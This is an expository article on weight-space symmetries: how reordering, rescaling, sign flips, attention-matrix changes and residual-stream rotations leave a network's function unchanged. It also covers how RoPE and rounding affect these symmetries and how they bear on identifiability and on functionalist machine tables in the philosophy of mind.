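# Weight-space symmetries: different parameter settings that realize the same network function

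## What are a network's weights, its function and its machine table?

A weight-space symmetry is a change to a neural network's weights that does not change the function the network computes. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers set by training. Two networks with the same design and the same weights give the same output on every input, but many different settings of the weights also give exactly the same function. Networks trained separately on one task often behave alike even though their weights have little obvious similarity.

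The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to average, compress or compare trained networks. It also bears on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is, whatever it consists of. Early functionalists stated this view using machine tables, which are lists of rules like those that govern a vending machine. A trained network seems a convenient test case because anyone with the file can read every number in it, but it is less obvious which of the network's features should count as the table.

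### A network with nine parameters

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called its bias, and applies a nonlinear activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

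A case small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output y:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = A + B$$

This network has nine parameters. Unit A has incoming weights 1 and −1, unit B has −1 and 1, both have an outgoing weight of 1, and the three biases (one for each hidden unit, one for the output) are zero. On the input (5, 3), unit A gives 2 and unit B gives 0, so the output is 2. On (3, 5), unit A gives 0 and unit B gives 2, so the output is again 2. The network function is the map from every possible input to its output, which here is the distance between the two input numbers.

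Training sets the weights of a large network. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures the loss (a score for how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples) and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. According to the lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2026), ReLU is popular because its slope is constant for positive inputs, which keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers.

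### A transformer language model

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next token. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

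Nearly all large language models are transformers. According to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a transformer first looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total for each position in the text. The rest of the network is a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, and every component in a block reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it.

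The first of a block's two main components, the attention layer, moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, each with its own weight matrices. One matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and another turns the vector of each token up to and including the current one into a key. For each key, the head multiplies query and key entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries, which gives one score per token. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. A third matrix produces a value vector for each token, and the head multiplies each value vector by its token's share and adds them up. An output matrix converts the heads' combined result back to d numbers.

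The feedforward layer works on each position separately. It has the same structure as the nine-parameter network above but is much wider. It applies a matrix and a bias, then a ReLU, then another matrix and bias. A normalization step before each component keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last block, one more matrix and a softmax turn the final vector into next-token probabilities.

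The original 2017 transformer used vectors with 512 entries and feedforward layers with 2,048 hidden units, so each feedforward layer had 2,099,712 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters in total, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest current models have many trillions.

Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends. A conversation changes the input text and therefore the activations, the temporary numbers that pass through the units, but not the weights. The network function maps text to probabilities and does not include the random draw from those probabilities, so a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions even though its function has not changed.

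### From parameters to functions

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the field, describe the relation between weights and behavior with a single map. Let Θ be the set of all parameter settings for one architecture and F the set of functions from inputs to outputs. The realization map ρ sends each setting θ to the function ρ(θ) that the network computes with it. The fiber of a function f is everything that lands on f:

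$$\rho^{-1}(f) = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid \rho(\theta) = f\}$$

A network's function does not determine its weights, so a fiber can hold more than one point. In the small network, exchanging units A and B, each with all its weights, changes the list of nine numbers, since the first unit now has incoming weights −1 and 1 where it had 1 and −1. The sum A + B does not depend on the order, so both lists lie in the fiber of the distance function. An exchange of this kind is a symmetry, meaning that it leaves the output unchanged on every input, whatever weights it starts from. A point's orbit is the set of all settings that a stated group of symmetries can reach from that point.

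People who call two networks "the same" may mean any of four things, and the differences matter later.

The strictest is *same weights*. The two parameter lists agree number for number, as they do in two copies of one downloaded file.

Two networks are in the *same orbit* when some symmetry in the stated group maps one network's list of weights to the other's. For example, the small network stays in the same orbit when A and B are exchanged.

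Two weight settings realize the *same function* if their outputs agree on every possible input, whether or not a known symmetry connects the weights. Suppose the small network only had to compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Unit A could compute this alone with an outgoing weight of 1, while B's outgoing weight is 0. Or both units could have A's incoming weights and outgoing weights of one half. The function is the same, but reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one arrangement into the other, because neither operation can change an outgoing weight of one half to zero.

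The loosest grade is *similar behavior*, where the networks agree, or do about equally well, on the inputs tested. Changing B's outgoing weight in the distance network from 1 to −1 makes the network compute x₁ − x₂. The altered network matches the original on any test set where the first number is always larger, but on (3, 5) the original gives 2 and the altered network gives −2. Zhao and colleagues cover this looser agreement with separate definitions for weight changes that preserve the output only on a given batch of data, or that preserve only the average loss over a distribution.

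Two weight settings that match at one grade also match at every looser grade, but not necessarily at stricter ones. Tests of trained language models can usually establish only similar behavior, because nobody can run a model on every possible text. Showing that two weight settings share a function requires a proof, which for symmetries is often a line of algebra.

### The vending machine

Functionalism deals with a different kind of sameness, between minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of its internal constitution. A functionalist might define pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end, and wincing.

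The version that uses machine tables comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Putnam in 1960 drew only an analogy between mental states and the states of a Turing machine (an idealized computer). A Turing machine's states are defined by how they affect and are affected by inputs, outputs and one another, and mental states seemed to be defined in the same way. By 1967 Putnam had identified mental states with machine states. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, a reprint of the 1967 paper) proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and that the organism is a probabilistic automaton. Such an automaton has a table that gives, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and of every motor output.

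Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten). Block criticized functionalism, but his example has become a standard way to explain it.

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

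When the machine is in S1, a nickel produces no output and moves it to S2. A second nickel produces a Coke and returns it to S1. The table contains only the coins, the drinks and the transitions between states. It doesn't describe S2 as "five cents already paid", though that is a natural reading. S1 can therefore be defined only as the first of two states related so that a nickel in the first leads to the second with no output, a nickel in the second leads back to the first with a Coke, and so on through the four cells. Swapping the names S1 and S2 throughout leaves the rules unchanged. Tables that differ only in the names of their states are isomorphic.

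Any system whose states stand in these relations realizes the table. Block (1996) writes in *What is functionalism?* that the states can have "virtually any natures", as long as those natures connect them to one another and to the coins and drinks. Block adds that S1 might be a position of gears in one machine and an electronic state in another, and that the same type of transistor might do quite different jobs in two machines.

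Block requires a system that realizes a machine table to satisfy the table's counterfactuals: if the input had been different, the system would have given the output and next state that the table lists for that input. Without this requirement, someone could shout "one" at a bucket of water twice, label the bucket's two successive physical conditions S1 and S2, and claim that the water had followed some table. Similarly, two networks have the same function only if they give the same output for every input they could receive, including those they never receive.

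Philosophers call the general point multiple realizability, and Putnam used it to argue against the theory that mental states are brain states. A defender of that theory has to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. Putnam granted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes independently. But the theory covers every mental state, so it would be refuted if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in the octopus and the mammal.

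Things made of different materials can share a physical property, as Block noted. Wood and metal, for example, can have the same temperature. To show that a machine state is not a physical property, the argument therefore needs the stronger claim that no physical property belongs to all the state's realizations and to nothing else. It is hard even to imagine such a property for the Coke machine's S1.

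### Tables, behavior and beliefs

Behaviorists had also defined mental states without mentioning what those states consist of. They identified a state with dispositions to respond to stimuli, so that believing it will rain might be the disposition to take an umbrella. But someone who enjoys getting wet may believe it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. A belief's effects depend on the person's other mental states, and a machine table can express that dependence because its rules mention states as well as inputs. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, reports another objection of Putnam's, that a community of perfect actors could be in pain while having all the behavioral dispositions of people who feel no pain.

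So a functionalist requires the right inner organization as well as the right behavior. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) contrast this with a mousetrap, which can have anything inside it as long as it catches mice. A vending machine, as defined by its machine table, must also have the states in the table. Two machines can therefore behave identically but have different tables. For example, one could add a third state, S3, to the Coke machine, have it respond to every coin exactly as S1 does, and let a nickel in S2 lead to S3 instead of S1. No sequence of coins would distinguish the new machine from the old one, but its table has three states instead of two, so renaming the states cannot make the tables match.

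A functionalist might reply that S1 and S3 are one state under two labels. Putnam's definitions allow this reply. He observed that one physical system can realize many automata at once, so he defined a system's functional organization relative to a description of it.

Machine tables are also an awkward fit for beliefs because the Coke machine is in either S1 or S2, never both, whereas a person believes thousands of things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason most later functionalists define mental states through a psychological theory instead. They take all the theory's claims about pains, beliefs and desires, replace each mental term with a variable, and define pain as whatever occupies the pain position in the resulting pattern of causes and effects. A system can have states in many of these positions at once.

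Most of those thousands of beliefs are idle at any given moment. Someone fast asleep still believes that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds over time whether or not it is in use, and contrast it with an occurrent thought, such as the one that comes to mind when a quiz host asks for the author. A language model's weights and activations offer a rough parallel. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a good model, asked who wrote the book, assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". The program computes the activations behind that answer when it processes the question and can discard them afterwards, while the weights remain.

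Different weights can give a language model the same network function. This poses a problem for the idea that the weights are the model's machine table, and for the idea that its standing beliefs, if it has any, are stored among them. The machine table might be the weights, the network function, or something between the two, such as the steps that lead from the input to the output. It is also unclear whether a belief can be identified with particular weights if a model with different weights could hold the same belief.

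## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show two of these changes:

$$f(x) = 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

The first unit has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For the second unit, these values are −1, 2 and 3. At x = 3, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so the network's output is 2·2 + 3·0 = 4.

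Swapping the two units, each with all its parameters, gives 3·ReLU(2 − x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which at x = 3 is 0 + 4 = 4. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias of the unit that now comes second, and halving its outgoing weight, gives 3·ReLU(2 − x) + 1·ReLU(2x − 2), which at x = 3 is also 0 + 4 = 4. The parameter list has changed from (1, −1, 2, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 2, −2, 1). The output is the same for every x, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms and ReLU(2x − 2) is always twice ReLU(x − 1).

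### Reordering, rescaling and flipping hidden units

With more units it is easier to write the layer with matrices:

$$h = \sigma(W_1x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2h + b_2$$

Each row of W₁ holds one unit's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The activation function σ acts on each unit's input separately.

A permutation matrix P puts the entries of a vector in a new order, and its transpose P^⊤ restores the old one. To reorder the hidden units, change the parameters like this:

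$$W_1 \to PW_1, \qquad b_1 \to Pb_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2P^{\top}$$

Since σ does the same thing to every entry, reordering before or after σ gives the same result: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The output becomes W₂P^⊤Pσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and P^⊤P is the identity, so the function is unchanged. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990 and, according to Zhao and colleagues, constructed a cone in parameter space that contains a reordered copy of every weight setting.

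Rescaling works for ReLU because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive number c. Let D be a diagonal matrix with one positive factor for each unit. The change is

$$W_1 \to DW_1, \qquad b_1 \to Db_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2D^{-1}$$

Each unit's output is multiplied by its factor, and the next matrix divides the factor out. Negative factors don't work, because ReLU(−2) is 0 rather than −2. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, proves a more general version for units that raise the rectified value to a power α. Multiplying such a unit's input by c multiplies its output by c^α, so the next layer has to divide by c^α. Mohan also suggests that someone who has to hand over a network's parameters could hand over a reordered and rescaled copy, which works identically but hides the original numbers.

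Tanh units cannot be rescaled this way, but they do allow one change besides reordering. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the function unchanged. In the formula above, D may therefore contain only 1s and −1s. For a sigmoid unit with outgoing weight v, the same reversal works if v is added to the next layer's bias, because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z).

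Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many language models use instead of ReLU, have no nontrivial scaling symmetry, as Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) note in *Interfaces and Modules*. Their paper also distinguishes universal symmetries, which preserve the function for any weights, from accidental ones, which require special weights. For example, a ReLU unit that always outputs zero creates an accidental symmetry, because its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. Everything below concerns universal symmetries.

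In a deep network, these changes can be made independently at every hidden layer, because the weight matrix after each layer undoes that layer's change before it reaches the next layer's units.

### Inside an attention layer

A transformer has more symmetries than a plain feedforward network because some of its matrices are multiplied together with no activation function between them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the main families of symmetries.

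The simplest change to an attention layer is reordering its heads. Programs usually join the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. This is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. The order of addition doesn't matter, so swapping two heads leaves the function unchanged, provided that their query, key, value and output weights all move together.

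Each head also has freedom inside it. Write x_m for the vector of the token that is looking and x_n for the vector of a token it looks at. The score between them, before the division by a constant, is the product of a query and a key:

$$(W_Qx_m)^{\top}(W_Kx_n) = x_m^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_n$$

Suppose the query is (2, 3) and the key is (4, 1), so that the score is 8 + 3 = 11. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key gives (4, 3) and (2, 1), and the score is still 11. The change does not have to treat the entries one by one. Any invertible matrix M can mix them:

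$$W_K \to MW_K, \qquad W_Q \to (M^{-1})^{\top}W_Q$$

Replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with M^{-⊤}W_Q, for any invertible matrix M, changes the queries and keys but leaves every attention score the same. The product W_Q^⊤W_K becomes W_Q^⊤M⁻¹MW_K, and M⁻¹M cancels, so the product is invariant even though its factors change. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes describing heads by such products from the start. Li and Shen use the same idea to match heads between models.

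Values and output weights have a freedom of their own. If a_n is the share of attention that token n receives, the head adds this to the residual stream:

$$W_O\sum_n a_n W_Vx_n$$

Each share is a single number, so it scales a value vector without mixing its entries. Therefore, if we replace W_V by MW_V and W_O by W_OM⁻¹, M⁻¹ and M cancel as before. This M need not be related to the matrix for the queries and keys.

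Some attention layers add a bias vector b to every key, and b can take any value without affecting the output. The bias changes the score of a query q with a key k from q·k to q·k + q·b, and the added term q·b is the same for every key. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this term multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculated that these internal changes account for a fraction 1/(2H) of an attention layer's parameters when the layer has H heads of the usual width. In the original 2017 transformer, for example, vectors have 512 entries and each of the 8 heads is 64 wide, so the four matrices of an attention layer contain 4 × 512² = 1,048,576 weights. Each head allows a choice of two 64-by-64 matrices M, each with 4,096 entries. That gives 8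 × 2 × 4,096 = 65,536 free entries, or one sixteenth of the weights. With a single head 512 wide, the fraction would be one half.

The rules for a head are easy to get slightly wrong, as Kozyra and Bronstein show with a numerical test. They built an attention layer with two heads of width four and random weights, and numbered the eight positions inside the heads. For each of the 40,320 possible reorderings, they moved the query, key, value and output weights of each position together and compared the layer's outputs before and after. Exactly 1,152 reorderings left the outputs unchanged to within a billionth, and these were the ones that kept each head's four positions together. The other 39,168 mixed positions from different heads and changed the function. A head's value positions can also move independently of its query-key positions, which brings the number of valid rearrangements to 663,552.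 They tested 4,000 of those at random, and all passed.

### What rotary position encoding rules out

Attention as described so far does not depend on how far apart two tokens are. The original transformer encodes position by adding a position-dependent vector to each token's vector before the first layer. This changes the inputs to the heads but not the computation inside them, so all the freedoms above remain, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*.

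Most recent language models use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead, and here the effect on the symmetries is large. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, only the difference between their turns matters, and the score becomes

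$$x_m^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}\,R_{n-m}\,W_K\,x_n$$

where R is the matrix that performs the turn. Now M⁻¹ and M no longer meet, because R stands between them. They cancel only if M can move past R, that is, if MR = RM for every possible distance.

Most matrices fail this test. For example, a quarter turn moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1). Doubling the first coordinate before the turn gives (0, 2), but doubling it after the turn gives (0, 1). The only operations that commute with turning a plane are turning it by some further angle, stretching it equally in all directions, or doing both. Mixing two pairs also fails, because they turn at different speeds. Tran and colleagues conclude that M can apply one turn and one stretch to each pair, which is the same as multiplying each pair by a nonzero complex number.

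A head 128 entries wide has 64 pairs, so this leaves 128 free numbers out of the 16,384 in an unrestricted M. Morrow finds the same reduction, from D² to D for a head of width D. Bento and Seabra's *Gauge Quant* (2026), a paper on compressing models, counts only half as many because it allows turns but not stretches. RoPE does not act on the values, so the value-output symmetry still has 16,384 free numbers.

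Many models also save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The same change must then apply to every query head in a group, to compensate for the change to their shared key head. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) checks the simplest case, multiplying the queries by a number and dividing the keys by it, or the reverse. The factors still cancel in an architecture that combines shared heads with RoPE and the other usual modern components, but there is one factor per group instead of one per head.

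Tran and colleagues think that RoPE's smaller symmetry group may help explain its popularity, because more parameter settings then give different functions. Morrow makes a similar suggestion about using many heads, but cautions that designs that remove redundancy also change what attention can compute, so a model could be better because of either change. The same caution applies to RoPE.

### Feedforward layers and the residual stream

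The feedforward layers of the original transformer use ReLU, so their units allow both reordering and positive rescaling. Many newer models have a gated layer, which computes two numbers for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

$$y = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\varphi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and φ is usually SiLU. The gate branch goes through φ, which has no scaling symmetry. The value branch, W_up x, does not go through an activation function, so it can be rescaled. Li and Shen multiply each row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of W_down by the same number. The number can be negative, unlike with ReLU. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function the same, as long as each unit's gate row, value row and outgoing column move together.

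We cannot mix the units of a feedforward layer the way we can mix the entries of a query. Suppose two ReLU units receive 1 and −1. They output 1 and 0, whose sum and difference are both 1. If we took the sum and difference before the ReLU, the units would receive 0 and 2 and would output 0 and 2. No later matrix can correct this mismatch for all inputs. Bento and Seabra wanted to rotate the hidden activations of such layers anyway, because rotation makes them easier to store at low precision. They had to leave one of the two rotations in the program as an extra multiplication, which slowed the feedforward block by 3 to 5 percent. Rotating the values caused no such slowdown, because both rotations could be merged into the value and output weight matrices.

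The last family involves the whole model at once, and it exists because no activation function acts on the residual stream itself. Let G be a rotation of the stream's d-dimensional space (reflections are allowed as well). Multiply everything that writes to the stream by G, including the token vectors at the start, and make every matrix that reads from it undo the rotation first:

$$W_{\mathrm{write}} \to GW_{\mathrm{write}}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{read}} \to W_{\mathrm{read}}G^{\top}$$

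The orthogonal matrix G rotates every vector added to the residual stream, so it rotates their sum in the same way. Each matrix that reads from the stream includes a factor of G^⊤, which reverses the rotation because G^⊤G = I.

The normalization step between the stream and each reading matrix is the one obstacle. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies every entry by a trained number, its gain. The division causes no trouble, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. The gains do, because stretching the axes by unequal amounts and then rotating is different from rotating first. But a gain only rescales one column of the matrix that comes next, so it can move into that matrix:

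$$W\,(\gamma\odot n) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n$$

Here n is the normalized vector and γ is the list of gains. Once every reading matrix has absorbed the gains in front of it, all the gains equal 1 and the rotation leaves the function unchanged. A model that uses the same table for its token vectors and its final matrix first needs two separate copies, because only the final matrix absorbs a gain. Li and Shen credit the absorption trick to earlier work by Ashkboos and colleagues, which also covers the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so the conversion needs another step to make every component write vectors whose entries average zero.

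François and Ravera warn that a full transformer block, with LayerNorm, biases and activation functions, is not invariant under arbitrary changes of basis. This is true of an unmodified block, but Li and Shen's construction handles each of these parts. It absorbs LayerNorm's gains into the weight matrices, rotates the biases that components add to the residual stream along with the rest of the stream, and leaves the hidden units, where the activation functions act, unrotated.

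RMSNorm also cancels any overall scaling of its input, so everything written to the residual stream could be doubled without changing the network's output. In practice this holds only approximately, because implementations add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

### Separate copies and continuous families

Reordering and sign flips are discrete symmetries, so the copies they produce are separate points in parameter space. Scaling and rotation are continuous. In the opening example, the first unit can have incoming weight c, bias −c and outgoing weight 2/c for any positive c. Varying c moves the parameters along a curve on which the function stays the same.

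A continuous family can still consist of separate pieces. For instance, invertible matrices have either a positive or a negative determinant, and any continuous path from one kind to the other passes through a matrix that has no inverse.

The number of discrete copies grows very fast. A layer of n units has n! orders, and the layers multiply. Llama 2 7B, one of the models Bento and Seabra worked with, has 32 feedforward layers of 11,008 units each. Stirling's formula for factorials gives

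$$\log_{10}(11{,}008!) \approx 39{,}712.8, \qquad 32 \times 39{,}712.8 \approx 1{,}270{,}810$$

So there are roughly 10 to the power 1.27 million ways to order the units. Each order gives a different list of weights, provided no two units in a layer are exact duplicates. Reordering the 32 heads in each attention layer multiplies the count by 10 to the power 1,133, which is small by comparison.

The following table compares the two kinds of symmetry for a model of this size, with vectors of 4,096 entries and heads 128 wide. For the continuous symmetries, it gives the number of independent directions, which is how many numbers one can choose freely.

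| Change | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering heads | Discrete | About 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders per layer |
| Reordering feedforward units | Discrete | About 10 to the power 39,713 orders per layer |
| Query-key change, with RoPE | Continuous | 4,096 directions per layer |
| Value-output change | Continuous | 524,288 directions per layer |
| Scaling the value branch | Continuous | 11,008 directions per layer |
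| Rotating the residual stream | Continuous | 8,386,560 directions for the whole model |

The model has 6.7 billion parameters, and the continuous directions total about 26 million. These symmetries therefore account for only about 0.4 percent of the directions in which the weights can move, even though the number of copies is huge.

Two parameter settings with the same function can still differ in ways that matter for training. Many training runs include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the opening example, the first unit's three parameters contribute 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 to that sum, and after the doubling they contribute 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Bento and Seabra use only rotations, partly because a rotation leaves the sum unchanged.

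The two networks also train differently. The gradient for a unit's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, which the change reduced from 2 to 1. A plain gradient step therefore moves the doubled incoming weight only half as far, and after that step the two networks compute different functions. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, no standard training algorithm avoids this for transformers in general.

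### Rounding

All the cancellations above are exact in real arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. In BF16 the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Reordering hidden units changes the order in which numbers are added, so it can change the result.

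A few symmetries remain exact under rounding. Swapping the terms of a two-term sum doesn't change the result, and doubling or halving a binary number is exact unless the result is too large or too small to store. Both steps of the opening example therefore leave the function exactly the same on a computer too. With more than two terms, the order of addition can change the result. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) examines a layer that adds up the outputs of six small feedforward networks in BF16, and tries all 720 orders of addition. Swapping the first two terms never changed the result, so at most 360 distinct results were possible, and all 360 occurred.

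A single discrepancy is usually small. In one case from *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), two programs multiplied the same matrices and returned 0.1631 and 0.1621, which are neighboring numbers in BF16. But small discrepancies can add up from layer to layer. They also depend heavily on precision. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes a model whose answers should not depend on the order of certain inputs. Reordering those inputs caused minor inconsistencies at low precision, but the developers saw none with 32-bit numbers.

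Bento and Seabra come closest to measuring the effect of a weight symmetry itself on a full language model. They trained Llama 2 7B a little further and evaluated it with and without their rotations, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In BF16, the perplexity was 4.08 both with and without the rotations. For a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it was 9.56 in both cases. The rotations did no noticeable damage, although the test used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and perplexity is an average that can hide changes in individual predictions.

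However, when Bento and Seabra rounded the weights of Llama 2 7B more coarsely, to 4 bits (at most 16 levels), perplexity rose to 13.22 without the rotations and only to 5.45 with them. Rounding depends on the individual numbers, and the rotations had spread the largest ones more evenly. Two settings that are equivalent at full precision can therefore produce compressed models of very different quality.

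If a program always picks the most probable token, a tiny numerical difference changes its choice only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, according to *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026). For example, such a difference is unlikely to make a token with probability 0.33 overtake one with probability 0.44. But once a different token is chosen, all the text after it can differ.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows how much rounding differences can change a model's answers in an unusual setup that feeds its continuous outputs back into it instead of one chosen token at a time. Two runs used the same weights and questions and differed only in how the program batched its calculations. On 128 addition problems in BF16, 47 percent of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers changed between runs, as did 41 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's. When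 the experimenters stopped rounding differences from carrying over between steps, the shares fell to 0.8 percent and zero. Ordinary text generation discards most small differences each time it picks a token, so a normal user would probably see far fewer changed answers.

The weights did not change in that experiment. Rounding can make two symmetric copies of a model give different outputs, but it can also do this to two runs of the same copy. The symmetries are exact for the function that the weights define in real arithmetic, and any actual run only approximates that function.

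## Do the known symmetries account for every way to get one function?

An orbit always lies inside a fiber but may not fill it, as in the earlier example of a network with an unused or duplicated hidden unit. When the orbit fills the fiber, the parameters are identifiable up to symmetry, meaning that the exact function determines the weights except for the choice among symmetric copies. Mathematicians have proved identifiability up to symmetry for almost all weight settings of tanh networks and of single attention layers. It fails in whole regions of the parameter space of ReLU networks, and nobody has proved it for a complete transformer.

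### Why the function of a tanh network fixes its weights

A network with one input and one hidden layer of n tanh units computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\tanh(w_jx + b_j)$$

As Zhao and colleagues report, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of such a network fixes its weights up to the order and signs of the units. The theorem requires the network to be irreducible, which means three things:

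- No outgoing weight v is zero.
- No incoming weight w is zero, since such a unit would give the same output for every x.
- No two units have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same pair with both signs reversed.

The proof starts with two irreducible networks that compute the same function. Their difference is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh units, and it equals zero for every x. If a unit of one network matches a unit of the other, up to sign, the two combine into a single term. The remaining step is to show that the sum can be zero everywhere only if every coefficient in it is zero.

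Complex numbers make this fairly easy. The function tanh(z) has a pole at iπ/2, meaning that it grows without limit as z approaches that point. The poles of tanh(x) closest to the real axis are at x = ±iπ/2, and those of tanh(2x) are at ±iπ/4. No multiple of tanh(x) can cancel the pole at iπ/4, because tanh(x) is finite there. In general, the poles of a unit lie on a vertical line through −b/w, and the nearest ones are π/(2|w|) above and below the real axis. Two units with the same line and the same |w| would match up to sign, and we have already combined those. Among the units on a line, the one with the largest |w| therefore has a pole closer to the real axis than any of the others. Nothing else can cancel that pole, so the unit's coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument for the remaining units shows that their coefficients are zero too. With several inputs, the same argument works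 along a well-chosen straight line through the input space.

Every unit in one network therefore has a partner in the other, with the same outgoing weight up to sign. The fiber contains exactly 2ⁿ × n! points, which is 8 for two hidden units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved a version for deeper tanh networks in 1993. Its conditions are stricter (for example, no weight or bias may be zero), but weights drawn at random satisfy them with probability 1. Under these conditions, the function also determines the number of layers and units.

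### Idle and duplicate units

Sussmann's conditions exclude networks that have more units than their function needs. Suppose a network with two tanh units computes 3·tanh(2x + 1), which one unit could compute alone. If the second unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can take any values without changing the function.

The two units can also be duplicates, both with incoming weight 2 and bias 1. Their outgoing weights then only need to add up to 3. At x = 0, each unit outputs tanh(1), or about 0.762. Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 give 0.762 + 1.523 = 2.285, and weights of 5 and −2 give 3.808 − 1.523 = 2.285. All the pairs that add up to 3 form an infinite straight line in parameter space. A network with only one hidden unit can compute the same function at just two settings, which are isolated points.

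A spare unit can also connect copies that would otherwise be separate. Suppose a function needs two tanh units but the network has three, and unit 3 is idle. We can make units 1 and 2 trade places without changing the function at any moment:

1. Slide unit 3's incoming weight and bias until they match unit 1's. This has no effect, because unit 3's outgoing weight is zero. Then gradually move the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3, which leaves unit 1 idle.
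2. Move unit 2's weights to unit 1 in the same way, which leaves unit 2 idle.
3. Move unit 3's weights to unit 2.

Matching the idle unit to a sign-reversed version of another unit also gives the sign flips. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that one extra unit per layer is enough to join all copies of a minimal tanh network into one connected set. In 2023, Farrugia-Roberts described the full set of parameter settings that realize a given function in tanh networks, including networks with redundant units.

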